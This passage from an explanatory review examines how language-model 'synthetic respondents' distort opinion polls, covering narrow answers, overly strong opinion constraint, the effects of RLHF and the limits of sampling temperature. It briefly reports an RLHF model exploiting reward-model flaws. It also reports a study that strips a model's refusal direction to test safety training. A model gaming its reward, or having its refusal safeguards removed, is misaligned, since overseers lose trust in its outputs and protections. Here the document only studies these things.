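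In January 2026, Shor and colleagues wrote that newer models had improved too little over older ones to suggest that further development would solve these problems. Stronger models have come out since, but the Pew report and Ratto's study, both more recent, still found unusually large errors for particular groups.

Verasight, which surveys real people for clients, has tested synthetic samples several times. It has a commercial interest in the results, but its figures resemble those from researchers without one. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, asked models about approval of Donald Trump and about the generic ballot, meaning which party people intend to vote for in congressional elections. According to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models missed the real percentages by 4 to 23 points. The average error for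 the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and the error on disapproval of Trump reached 15 points for some groups, including Black respondents. For one smaller group it reached 30 points, though part of that may be noise in the human poll, which probably included few members of that group.

Verasight later tried to build the strongest synthetic poll it could. Its study, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, concludes that synthetic samples can recover the broad pattern of partisan opinion on a narrow set of prominent political questions. The samples still failed on almost everything else and in the breakdowns by group. This is expected of models that rely on party, because party predicts opinions on prominent political questions much better than opinions on other subjects.

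### Opinions that fit together too well

Polls also show which opinions go together. Political scientists call the strength of these links "constraint". When constraint is high, a person's view on abortion predicts their view on taxes well.

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, measured constraint in the answers of 28 models and of participants in the 2024 General Social Survey. They used 52 attitude questions and gave the models demographic personas. They first estimated polychoric correlations between every pair of opinions. These treat each answer on an ordered scale as a rough measure of a continuous attitude, so a model's use of only a few of the options should not by itself distort the correlations much.

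They then measured constraint across the 52 opinions in two ways. The first was the share of total variation that lies along the first principal component, the single direction in which the opinions vary most. The second, effective dependence, is based on the determinant of the table of correlations. For two opinions with a correlation of r, the determinant is 1 − r², which is 1 when the opinions are uncorrelated and 0 when one completely determines the other. The same idea extends to 52 opinions. Constraint was substantially higher among the personas than among people.

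The two-party example shows how this can happen without any direct link between two opinions. Suppose the same 200 people also say whether they want stricter gun laws, with the same percentages as for the minimum wage, and that the two answers are unrelated within each party. The correlation between the two opinions then equals the share of variance that party explains, which is 0.09 for the people and 0.65 for the model. The model makes opinions on the minimum wage and gun laws look like parts of one belief system only because it exaggerates how far the parties differ on each.

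With many questions, the effect on the first component is large. If p opinions all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (p − 1)r) ÷ p.

For 52 questions like the two in the example, it would be 11% among people and 65% among the synthetic respondents. These numbers are invented, but Barrie and Cerina found evidence of the same mechanism. When they controlled for the persona traits, constraint fell far more for the models than for people. Much of the connection between a synthetic respondent's opinions therefore comes from the description in the prompt.

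Real opinions are also linked for reasons that a description doesn't contain. Two people of the same age, race and party may differ in how religious they are, and so disagree about both abortion and divorce. The law of total variance has a counterpart for two opinions, X and Y, which separates these sources:

Cov(X, Y) = Cov(E[X | B], E[Y | B]) + E[Cov(X, Y | B)].

The covariance, Cov, measures how much two answers vary together, and B is again the persona. The first term comes from differences between personas, and the second from links between opinions among people who share a persona. If a researcher sends each question in a separate call with no memory, as Suchecki and Florès did, the second term is zero, because only the persona connects one answer to the next. Even a perfect sampler would then miss the links within personas, and its respondents' opinions would usually be too weakly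 correlated. Models that show too much constraint under this procedure must therefore exaggerate the first term by more than the amount lost.

Barrie and Cerina also placed the generated answers on the dimensions they had found in the human data. The leading dimension was too prominent, and the secondary structure, meaning any pattern that remains after the main line of division, was missing. For instance, some people want generous welfare and strict policing while others want neither, and a single left–right line puts both groups near the middle. Aldahoul and colleagues found that some models' answers are strongly left-wing on one topic and right-wing on another. The two findings are compatible because Aldahoul and colleagues studied the views models express when they aren't asked to represent a party or demographic group, whereas Barrie and Cerina studied the people that models simulate.

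Few researchers have examined links between answers, and *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) calls the evidence thin. It describes one other recent example, a study of misinformation by Choi and colleagues, in which simulated respondents' belief in a false story correlated too closely with their intention to share it. Attitudes also predicted the answers too strongly, while the characteristics of a person's social network, which matter most among real people, predicted them too weakly. The review recommends treating correlations that are cleaner than those in human data as a failure. This is sensible because survey researchers normally welcome clean correlations and could easily mistake these for good data.

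### Who is missing from a synthetic sample

The missing variation corresponds to particular kinds of people, including those who disagree with their own party. On the income question in Sun and colleagues' data, these dissenters were much rarer among the generated partisans than among the real ones. A party strategist using generated responses to find out whether a policy would split the party's voters would see far too little opposition.

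Cross-pressured voters, whose opinions or loyalties pull them towards different parties, also become rare. In the two-question example, 45% of the people support exactly one of the two policies, but only 17.5% of the synthetic respondents do. The shortage grows with the number of questions, because fewer people follow the party line on all of them. Black Republicans can be cross-pressured in another way, when their race and their party are associated with different positions. A model that relies on party gives them the Republican position, even if they would have answered differently.

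GPT-5-mini's answers almost entirely left out people who take little interest in politics. Their absence is harder to notice because they often don't hold the opposite view to anyone. On questions reported by Suchecki and Florès, the Gemini and GPT-5-mini personas also overstated people's confidence in their own ability to take part in politics, by 0.62 and 0.53 standard deviations, and their belief that the political system gives people like them some influence, by 0.38 and 0.47. A sample like this has too few people who feel that politics is not for them or that nobody in politics listens to them.

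Some of these people would tell an interviewer that they don't know. In Morris's test, about 3% of the human respondents gave that answer, but even the best model almost never did. Even 3% of a poll can be larger than the gap between two candidates.

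## Why the answers are narrow: training, prediction and the comparison with overfitting

Dissenters and undecided people do appear in the text that language models learn from, and the first stage of training penalises a model for leaving them out. In this stage, called pretraining, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a share pᵢ of similar passages continue with answer i, and the model gives that answer the probability qᵢ, the average penalty is

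−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ,

which is lowest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. Suppose that 60% of the writers who fit a description support a policy and 40% oppose it. A model that gives "support" a probability of 0.60 has an average penalty of 0.67, and one that gives it 0.95 has an average penalty of 1.23. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards the mix of opinions in its text. That mix differs from the public's, but it is still a mix, so researchers have mostly looked for the cause of the narrowness in what happens afterwards.

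### How preference training concentrates answers

After pretraining, developers usually train the model on example conversations, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers with higher rewards. A penalty limits how far the model can drift from its version before RLHF.

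Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the formula for the ideal result of this procedure:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward).

β is large when the penalty for moving away is weak. Suppose raters disagree, with 55% preferring answer A to answer B. The standard reward model, Bradley–Terry, turns this into a reward gap of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.20. Training then multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.20β).

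| β | Odds of A multiplied by | Probability of A if it started at 50% | Probability of A if it started at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 23% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 73% | 41% |
| 20 | 55 | 98% | 93% |

If the model starts evenly split between the two answers and β is 1, it reproduces the raters' split. With β at 20, it almost always gives the answer that a slight majority of raters prefer, even if it originally favoured the other one. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used a penalty weight of 0.05, which corresponds to a β of 20. However, the reward gap in the example is invented, and real training may stop well short of the ideal result. Raters also mostly judge whole replies for helpfulness and tone, and seldom vote on opinions. But if they find a tactful, moderate reply slightly better than a blunt one, training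 multiplies that slight preference in the same way.

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's answers without any rewards. It uses the same logarithmic penalty as pretraining, but if the examples always answer a certain kind of question the same way, the penalty is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1.

Dierking and colleagues tested both kinds of training on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. They trained models from OpenAI, Meta and Google towards one side, and the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to. At first they could take either side on instruction, but by the end of supervised fine-tuning Llama 3.1 could almost never do both, and when it failed it gave the trained answer to both prompts. A persona is also an instruction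 to take a particular side, so the result suggests how preference training could make personas sound alike.

In most of these failures, the model also couldn't identify which answer belonged to which side. A small amount of extra training on that task raised Llama's ability to follow both instructions from near zero to over 90%, and it mostly kept its trained default, so the other viewpoint was evidently easy to recover. However, the experiment was deliberately one-sided, and commercial models learn from many sorts of feedback at once. It therefore shows that preference training can cause these failures, but not how much this happens in ChatGPT or Gemini.

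### Models before and after preference training

Kirk and colleagues made the best-known early comparison, using a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They generated 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and measured how much the outputs differed in wording and meaning, and how often they contradicted one another. RLHF made the outputs for a single input much less diverse than supervised fine-tuning did. It also reduced diversity across different inputs on some measures, but by less. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and following instructions, so the study did not test political opinions. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, saw the same trend in much larger models at ByteDance, where the entropy of the responses fell continuously during RLHF.

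In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) studied simulated people more directly. They tested five pairs of small open models. In most pairs, both models had been trained to follow instructions but only one had also had preference training, so comparing them isolates the effect of preference training unusually well. One task asked 150 simulated people which colour they associated with words such as "chalk" and "obligation". Each answered twice, and the researchers compared the difference between one person's two answers with the differences between people. If the differences between people are much larger, individuals have their own stable associations, as real people do.

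Real people scored 15.82 on this measure, and every model scored far lower. Preference-trained models scored about the same as their counterparts without that training, or lower, except for a Gemma model in some of the tests. The average effect of preference training was −0.495. If that figure is in the same units as the human score, as it appears to be, most of the shortfall existed before preference training.

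The second task asked which of two animals or politicians was more like a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering method estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. For real people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. It was lower for most models, and preference training reduced it by a further 0.079 on average. The models were mostly no more diverse in their concepts of politicians than of animals. The simulated people disagreed at least as often as real people do, but their disagreements rarely divided them into distinct groups.

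Newer comparisons use survey questions. *SimBench* (2025) measured how far each model's distribution of answers was from people's. Base models tended to do better on questions that divide people, and instruction-tuned models on questions where people agree. This is expected if further training concentrates the answers on fewer options. It doesn't show that base models have learned how opinion divides, because a program that gave every option the same probability would also do best where people are evenly split.

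Using a base model, without the later training, can make answers too scattered instead of too uniform. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which drew 200 answers to each of many short descriptions of people or situations, the instruction-tuned models' answers had a smaller standard deviation than people's. The base models gave far more invalid answers, and their valid answers were unstable. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found no variation on one World Values Survey question in the answers of GPT-4o or of a preference-trained Tulu model also trained on survey answers. On another question, the answers of models without preference training varied more than people's.

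*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) notes that studies of personas giving the same answers have mostly or entirely used post-trained models, so they can't separate the effect of post-training from other causes. It compares matched pairs of base and post-trained models and finds that they have different strengths at two tasks, emulating a respondent and estimating how a population would answer. This distinction fits the finding by Jang and colleagues that instruction-tuned models can describe a distribution they fail to sample from.

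### The best guess for a persona

Statistical methods that have never had a human rater also produce narrow answers when they predict opinions. Suppose a method must give one number, g, for everyone with persona B, and loses points according to the squared error. Its average loss is

E[(Y − g)² | B] = Var(Y | B) + (E[Y | B] − g)².

The first term is the disagreement among people with the same persona, which no choice of g can reduce. The second is zero when g is the average of their answers, so that average is the best guess. Even a method that guesses every persona's average exactly will give answers that vary only as much as those averages do. The personas of Suchecki and Florès explain 19% of the variance in Europeans' answers, so with them such a method would lose the other 81%.

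*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* provides the most direct evidence. It uses a telephone survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's 2024 election. Three open models predicted each person's answers to 14 questions from five demographic facts, the person's answers to 28 other questions, and the overall distribution of answers to the 14. A random forest, trained on about 960 other participants, made the same predictions from the demographic facts and the 28 answers.

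| | Exact answers predicted | SD ratio | Variance ratio | SD ratio after removal of safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% | 0 | 0 | – |
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 | 0.14 | – |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 | 0.52 | – |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

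The study calls its measure of spread a variance ratio but calculates it by dividing standard deviations, so the language models lost more variance than a reader would assume from their ratios of 0.67 to 0.85. By this measure, the random forest lost about half the variance in people's answers, even though it was not trained on internet text or trained to please people.

Two of the language models kept more of the spread in people's answers than the random forest did, which the study counts in their favour. But variation only helps if it reflects how people differ, and some of theirs did not. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, the answers of Qwen and gpt-oss varied more than people's did, yet the three language models predicted the exact answer 23% of the time on average, against 56% for the random forest.

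The last column of the table comes from a procedure that finds the direction in a model's internal activity associated with refusing requests and removes it. If safety training were the main cause of the narrowness, the spread should have increased in every model. It increased slightly in gpt-oss, fell in Qwen, and fell a lot in Gemma. Accuracy dropped by 6.1 percentage points in gpt-oss, by 2.3 in Gemma and hardly at all in Qwen. These results are evidence against refusals as a general explanation. They are weaker evidence about preference training as a whole, because the procedure leaves most of its effects in place.

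The exaggerated differences between personas more likely come from what models have learned about groups, including outsiders' stereotypes of them, than from prediction or preference training. Prediction explains why simulated people with the same persona stop disagreeing, but a perfect predictor's persona averages would vary exactly as much as people's. The persona-driven variation in Gemini's answers was more than three times the human amount. Weaker steering after preference training would make personas more alike.

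### The accuracy-optimization hypothesis

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, offer a version of the prediction argument for questions with distinct options. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose views people adopt.) Suppose a share pᵢ of a group holds opinion i, and a model that knows nothing else about a person gives answer i with probability qᵢ. The chance that its answer matches the person's is

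U = Σ pᵢqᵢ.

If p₁ is the largest share, U can't exceed p₁, and it reaches p₁ when the model always gives the most common answer. In a group split 60 to 40, a model that gives each answer in those proportions matches people 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% for a model that always gives the majority answer. Li and colleagues' accuracy-optimization hypothesis is that training pushes models towards the second strategy. They contrast this with the biased-sample hypothesis, that the answers lack variety because some opinions are over-represented in the training text. The two are compatible, since biased training text could determine which answer the model treats as the most common.

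The researchers asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 about abortion and unauthorised immigrants, using 395 personas that combined sex, race, education and religion. They calculated the probability each model gave to each option rather than generating answers. For 80% of the personas, GPT-4 and the largest Llama gave a single abortion answer a probability above 0.95. In the American National Election Studies, over 95% of respondents chose the same answer in only 40% of the corresponding groups. On immigration, the share was 30% for the real groups and close to 100% for every model except the smallest Llama.

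The real contrast must be greater than the measured one, because small groups are more likely to be unanimous by chance, and a group of one always is. The survey had about 6,500 participants, so the 395 groups averaged about 16 people, and many must have been much smaller.

The match rates also support the hypothesis. With groups weighted by population share, a perfect sampler would have matched people's abortion answers 44% of the time, and always giving each group's most common answer would have matched 56%. GPT-4 matched 49%. On immigration, the benchmarks were 45% and 59%, and all four models matched 55%. A model that gives the answer it predicts is most common, and sometimes predicts wrongly, would score between the benchmarks.

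GPT-4's answers about abortion were sometimes far from the survey's results. With no persona, or with one made from up to three traits, its dominant answer was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. Once the personas also included religion, the dominant answer became that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. Half of the survey's participants chose the first answer and fewer than a quarter chose the second. Adding religion led the model to apply a stereotype of religious people across the whole sample.

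The hypothesis is weakest in its account of training. Li and colleagues attribute the strategy to next-token prediction, but the pretraining penalty is lowest for a model that gives each answer as often as it appears in the data, and rises steeply for one that is nearly certain of the majority answer. Their proof fits preference training much better. If answer i earns a reward rᵢ, the average reward is Σ qᵢrᵢ, which has the same form as U and is also highest when the model always gives one answer. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps it from doing so. The hypothesis is therefore best read as an account of what happens when single answers are rewarded, and the explanations from preference training and from prediction then describe largely the same process. This reading would also explain why a base model can keep a spread of answers that its tuned version loses, but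 it assumes that raters reward answers for being common, when they may equally reward them for being inoffensive.

### Models whose answers are too evenly spread

Some models instead give answers that are more varied than people's. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* reports this for census questions. After the researchers randomised the order of the options, the base models' answers had close to the maximum possible entropy on every question, however varied real Americans' answers were. The entropy of instruction-tuned models' answers differed more from question to question but was generally still higher than in the census. Even GPT-4, the most human-like of them, gave answers closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

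This conflicts less than it seems to with the evidence of narrow answers, because the adjustment averages over different orders of the options. In an example from the study, a model answers whether someone has given birth in the past year. With "yes" as option A, it gives A a probability of 0.82 and B 0.11. With "no" as option A, it gives A 0.80 and B 0.15. Rescaled to add to 1, the probability of "yes" is 0.88 in the first order and 0.16 in the second, which averages 0.52. The model strongly favours the letter A, whichever answer it stands for. A researcher who always used the same order would therefore call its answers narrow, and one who averaged over orders would call them random, but neither description would be evidence about opinions.

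Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space*, looked for excess variety inside seven pairs of small open models, each pair consisting of a base model and its tuned version. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity, to recognise which of six German parties had taken a given position. They used the probes to locate the parts of each network most associated with each party. They then gave the network descriptions of voters, including age, income and ideology, and measured how strongly each description activated those parts.

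In most models, the activity was spread more evenly over the six parties than real Germans' votes were. In the tuned Qwen2.5 model, for example, the normalised entropy was between 0.96 and 0.98 for every group of personas, compared with 0.64 to 0.88 among real voters grouped by ideology. The description of a voter hardly changed the balance between parties, whereas ideology changes it a great deal among real voters. Most base models leaned towards the far-right AfD, but tuning moved the associations towards the centre-right CDU and parties to its left.

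Dispersed associations inside a network can still produce narrow answers. The later layers can turn a slight advantage for one party into a probability near 1, and a researcher who records only the most likely answer removes the remaining variety. The probe results suggest that the narrowness in these models arises between the internal associations and the recorded answer. They also make it harder to argue that the models contain an accurate picture of the electorate that tuning hides, because the base models' associations were also mostly too dispersed.

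### Is narrowness a form of overfitting?

A model overfits when it fits its training data well but fits new data from the same source poorly, because it has learned chance features of the training data along with the general pattern. For example, if a decision tree trained on a survey keeps splitting until every participant has a separate branch, it reproduces all their answers perfectly, including those that came from mistakes or passing moods, but predicts new participants' answers poorly.

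Narrow survey answers resemble overfitting in some ways. An overfitted classifier is often far too confident about new cases, much as GPT-4 was about Americans' views on immigration. Overfitted methods also give some characteristics too much weight, as language models do with party affiliation. Preference training has its own kind of overfitting, in which the language model exploits flaws in the reward model. Shen and colleagues found that test scores rose until about 3,500 training steps and then declined, as the model learned phrasings that earned high rewards without being better answers.

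But overfitting doesn't normally reduce the spread of predictions. The overgrown tree has copied the training answers, so its predictions on the training data vary as much as those answers do (an SD ratio of 1). Its predictions for new people are too scattered. Too little spread is more typical of underfitting, in which a method has learned too little to tell people apart. For example, the logistic regression on Taiwanese demographics had an SD ratio of 0.38 and was barely more accurate than predicting the most common answer for everyone. Even a method that neither overfits nor underfits will make narrow predictions if the persona leaves most of the disagreement between people unexplained.

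Training experiments also show that narrow output differs from overfitting. Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles, which look very different. RLHF produced less diverse output than supervised fine-tuning but performed better on the news articles. Their "generalisation gap" is the drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar kinds of input, which is a harder test than new data of the same kind. In the ByteDance training, diversity fell continuously, whereas performance improved at first and only later got worse. When Dierking and colleagues left all questions about work and family out of the training, the trained side became just as dominant on those topics as on the others. The models had learned a general preference and applied it too widely, rather than memorising particular questions.

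The Taiwanese results support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Two of the language models predicted individuals' answers about 5 percentage points more accurately than always guessing the most common answer. Memorized poll results can't explain that advantage, because the prompt already included the overall percentages, and improving on the most common answer required predicting which individuals differed from the majority.

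Language models could still overfit to polls, and researchers could test for it. One sign would be that a model is accurate on questions pollsters ask often but not on equally difficult questions they rarely ask. The questions need to be equally difficult because the prominent political questions are also the ones where party best predicts people's answers. Verasight's synthetic samples were most accurate on these prominent questions, but the model may have either memorized poll results or relied on party. Another sign would be lower accuracy on surveys conducted after a model's training ended, or on reworded versions of familiar questions.

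The clearest sign of overfitting would be a model that reproduces the sampling error of a famous poll. Suppose one widely reported survey put support for a policy at 43%, while ten lesser-known ones averaged 47%. A model that has learned about public opinion should answer close to 47%, and one that has memorised the headline should answer 43%. The test is simpler for models fine-tuned on survey answers, because researchers know which questions and people the training included and can compare the model's results on those with its results on the ones left out.

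## What temperature does to a distribution of opinions

Raising the sampling temperature is the most obvious way to widen a model's narrow range of answers, since it only requires changing one number and no new training. It usually makes the answers vary more, but the software computes the new probabilities from the old ones alone, so the extra variation adds no information about who holds which opinion.

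### The formula

At temperature T, the software replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results so that they add to 1:

new pₖ = pₖ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

At T = 1 the distribution stays the same. As T approaches 0, the most likely option's probability approaches 1, and as T grows without limit, all the options become equally likely. The name "temperature" comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in each of its energy states. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the formula's use in statistics to 1958, when David Cox used it to test whether a set of predicted probabilities varied too much or too little.

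Sampling at temperature T raises the odds of one option against another to the power 1/T. At T = 2, odds of 100 to 1 become 10 to 1, and odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1. The order of the options never changes, so if "agree" is more likely than "disagree" at one temperature, it is more likely at every temperature.

### A five-point example

Suppose a model answers as one persona on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The probabilities at T = 1 are invented, and the other rows follow from the formula.

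| Temperature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.040 | 0.900 | 0.050 | 3.99 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.063 | 0.133 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 3.83 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.129 | 0.188 | 0.409 | 0.199 | 3.53 | 1.16 |
| Infinite | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 3.00 | 1.41 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 more than doubles the standard deviation, but it also moves the mean towards the midpoint. Option 4 has three options below it and only one above, so most of the probability it loses goes to lower answers. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) points out this tendency for ordered scales in general and proposes a correction that keeps the mean fixed. A researcher who raises the temperature to increase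 variance may therefore also make the answers more centrist.

Raising the temperature can at first move the mean away from the midpoint. For example, if the model gives the five options probabilities of 0.001, 0.001, 0.900, 0.050 and 0.048 for an independent voter, the mean is 3.14 at T = 1 and 3.39 at T = 2, because the options above the midpoint start with more probability than those below it. The mean returns towards 3 only at higher temperatures.

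We can add a second persona who mirrors the one in the table, with a probability of 0.900 on option 2, and generate equal numbers of answers for both.

| Temperature | Between-persona variance | Within-persona variance | Total variance | Share due to the persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.11 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.38 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.28 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 17% |
| Infinite | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |

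The overall mean is 3 in every row, so it gives no sign that the two sides are moving towards each other.

Raising the temperature brings the two personas closer together whether or not the model had put them too far apart. Judged by variance alone, this looks useful for a model that exaggerates the difference between groups and removes the disagreement inside them. At T = 4, the persona accounts for 17% of the variance, close to the 19% that Suchecki and Florès estimated for real Europeans. But on the questions where Ratto found that models already make group differences too small, a higher temperature would shrink those differences further.

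Raising the temperature can also make the overall result of a poll more lopsided, even though each persona's answers become less certain. Mattei and Loureiro prove that a higher temperature always spreads out the probabilities for a single choice, but note that this need not hold for averages over many cases. For example, if half the personas say yes with a probability of 0.99 and the other half with a probability of 0.20, 59.5% of the sample says yes. At T = 2 the two probabilities become 0.91 and 0.33, and the share saying yes rises to 62.1%.

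### When the shape is wrong

Suppose that the public the two personas represent is polarised, with 30% at each end of the scale, 15% at each of options 2 and 4, and 10% in the middle. The standard deviation of its opinions is 1.64. At T = 1, the generated sample has about 45% at each of options 2 and 4 and less than 3% at each end. Higher temperatures move answers outwards, but no temperature reproduces the public's distribution, because the share at each end never exceeds 20% and the standard deviation never exceeds 1.41, the values for an even split across the five options.

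If a model already matched this public perfectly, raising the temperature to 2 would reduce the standard deviation from 1.64 to 1.54. Raising the temperature always moves a distribution towards equal probability for every answer, and a divided public's opinions are more spread out than that.

The right amount of variety can also come with the wrong answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt coincide. They turn this into an effective number of options, 1 ÷ Σp², which is 4 if an answer is equally likely to be any of four options. One of their examples has six options:

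| Option | A | B | C | D | E | F | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 4.0 |
| Model, T = 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 3.0 |
| Model, T = 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 4.0 |

At a temperature of about 1.5, the model's answers are as varied as the target, but option F has a probability of only 0.05 when it should be as common as A. The model ranks F last, and no temperature can change that ranking. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports a similar result for real text. At a temperature of about 1.9, an OLMo model's output had the same entropy as its training data but not the same distribution.

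Skobelev and colleagues prove that changing the sampling temperature can recover a target distribution exactly only when the target's probabilities are proportional to some power of the model's. Suppose a group splits 60%, 30% and 10% over three parties, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The model's probabilities are too concentrated on the largest party, but they are the squares of the true shares, rescaled, so sampling at T = 2 restores the true split.

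Preference training could produce this kind of error. If the reward for each answer rose in proportion to the logarithm of its old probability, training would raise every probability to the same power, and one temperature would undo it. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that raters tend to favour answers the base model already considers likely, even when the answers are equally correct. But if raters also prefer inoffensive answers, a higher temperature weakens the effect of that preference and the differences in the old probabilities by the same factor.

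The same temperature would also have to suit every question. In the European data, GPT-5-mini's answers varied too little on interest in politics but too much on obedience. A researcher could choose a separate temperature for each question, but would need real answers to set it.

Even the best temperature may help little. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small Qwen model to draw from distributions that it could usually describe correctly. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave "heads" a probability of 0.678. Raising the temperature moves that figure towards 0.5 and lowering it moves it towards 1, so no temperature brings it near 0.005. For 100 distributions from families not used in their training experiments, they used the right answer to choose the best temperature for each one. This reduced the median sampling error by only 19%,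 from 0.589 to 0.478. (The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target and sampled probabilities, minus what a perfect sampler would score by chance.) Most of these distributions came from textbook probability problems, so the result is better evidence about sampling than about political opinions.

### Random answers and linked opinions

Real people's opinions on different questions are correlated. Suppose ten people fit the same persona description. Four are more religious than the description suggests and oppose both abortion and divorce, while the other six support both. A researcher asks a model about each issue in a separate call, at a temperature that happens to produce exactly 40% opposition on each.

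| | Oppose both | Support both | Oppose only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Model | 16% | 36% | 48% |

The distribution of answers to each question is exactly right, but almost half of the synthetic respondents hold a combination of views that none of the ten people hold. This happens because each question is asked in a separate call, so among respondents with the same persona, the answer to one question is unrelated to the answer to another. Changing the temperature cannot make them related.

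Raising the temperature also weakens the correlations between answers that come from differences between personas. If the two mirror-image personas in the five-point example answered two questions with the same probabilities, the correlation between the answers would be 0.88 at T = 1, 0.50 at T = 2 and 0.17 at T = 4. Since Barrie and Cerina found that opinions are too strongly correlated in models, a modest reduction could bring some correlations closer to the human ones. That would be partly luck, because the correlations among people who share a persona would still be missing. In the one direct test, Lee and Wang's *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), which used personality questionnaires, the correlations moved further from the human ones in all three models as the temperature rose.

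Putting all the questions into one prompt lets the model base later answers on earlier ones, which can preserve some of these links. The first answer is still drawn at random, though, and the model then has to give later answers that fit a person who would have given the first.

Random variation also largely cancels out in group totals. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), each persona answered questions about media use five times. Differences between repeated answers made up about 16% of the variance for Gemini and 66% for EXAONE, a Korean model. Yet three complete runs of the EXAONE panel had nearly the same average error, 13.7 to 13.8 percentage points, and averaging each persona's three answers did not change that error.

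### Rare answers and unusable ones

An option with almost no probability stays rare at moderate temperatures. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.9999, the other appears about once in 10,000 calls at T = 1 and still only about once in 100 at T = 2. Strongly favored answers also remain common in practice. In *B-score* (2025), GPT-4o still answered 7 about 40% of the time when asked for a random digit at a temperature of 1.5.

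In the European data, GPT-5-mini almost never gave the answer "not at all interested" in politics, although a fifth of the real participants did. If every persona had the model's overall probabilities, the temperature would have to rise to about 13 to match the real ratio between this answer and the model's most common one, "quite interested". At that temperature, all the options would be almost equally likely, including those that real people seldom choose.

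Long before then, most of the output would be unusable. A model samples from its whole vocabulary, and nearly every token in it is not a valid answer but still has a tiny probability. Suppose that, besides the five options in the earlier example, the vocabulary contains 100,000 other tokens, each with a probability of one in a billion at T = 1. The model would pick one of these tokens in 0.01% of answers at T = 1, 7% at T = 1.5, and 68% at T = 2.

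*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for text in general. Grammar and meaning rule out most words at most points in a sentence, but a model still gives each of those words a probability above zero. Raising the temperature makes both rare sensible words and nonsensical ones more likely, because the formula does not distinguish between them. In the paper's tests on stories and programming problems, outputs at higher temperatures covered little or no more of the range of good answers, and eventually covered less.

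Software that blocks every token except the answer options prevents nonsense answers. It adds no information about which of the rare options real people choose, so the answers still move closer to an even split as the temperature rises.

### Wording, stance and the portrayal of groups

A model samples hundreds of tokens to write a long answer, and most of them affect only the wording. Suppose a model opens an essay by supporting a policy with a probability of 0.98, and later chooses "important" over "crucial" with a probability of 0.60. At T = 1.2 the first probability falls only to 0.96, so about 96 essays in 100 still support the policy. But with hundreds of choices like the second, hardly any two essays will share the same wording. A researcher who measures diversity by counting different words will find high diversity, even though nearly all the essays take the same side.

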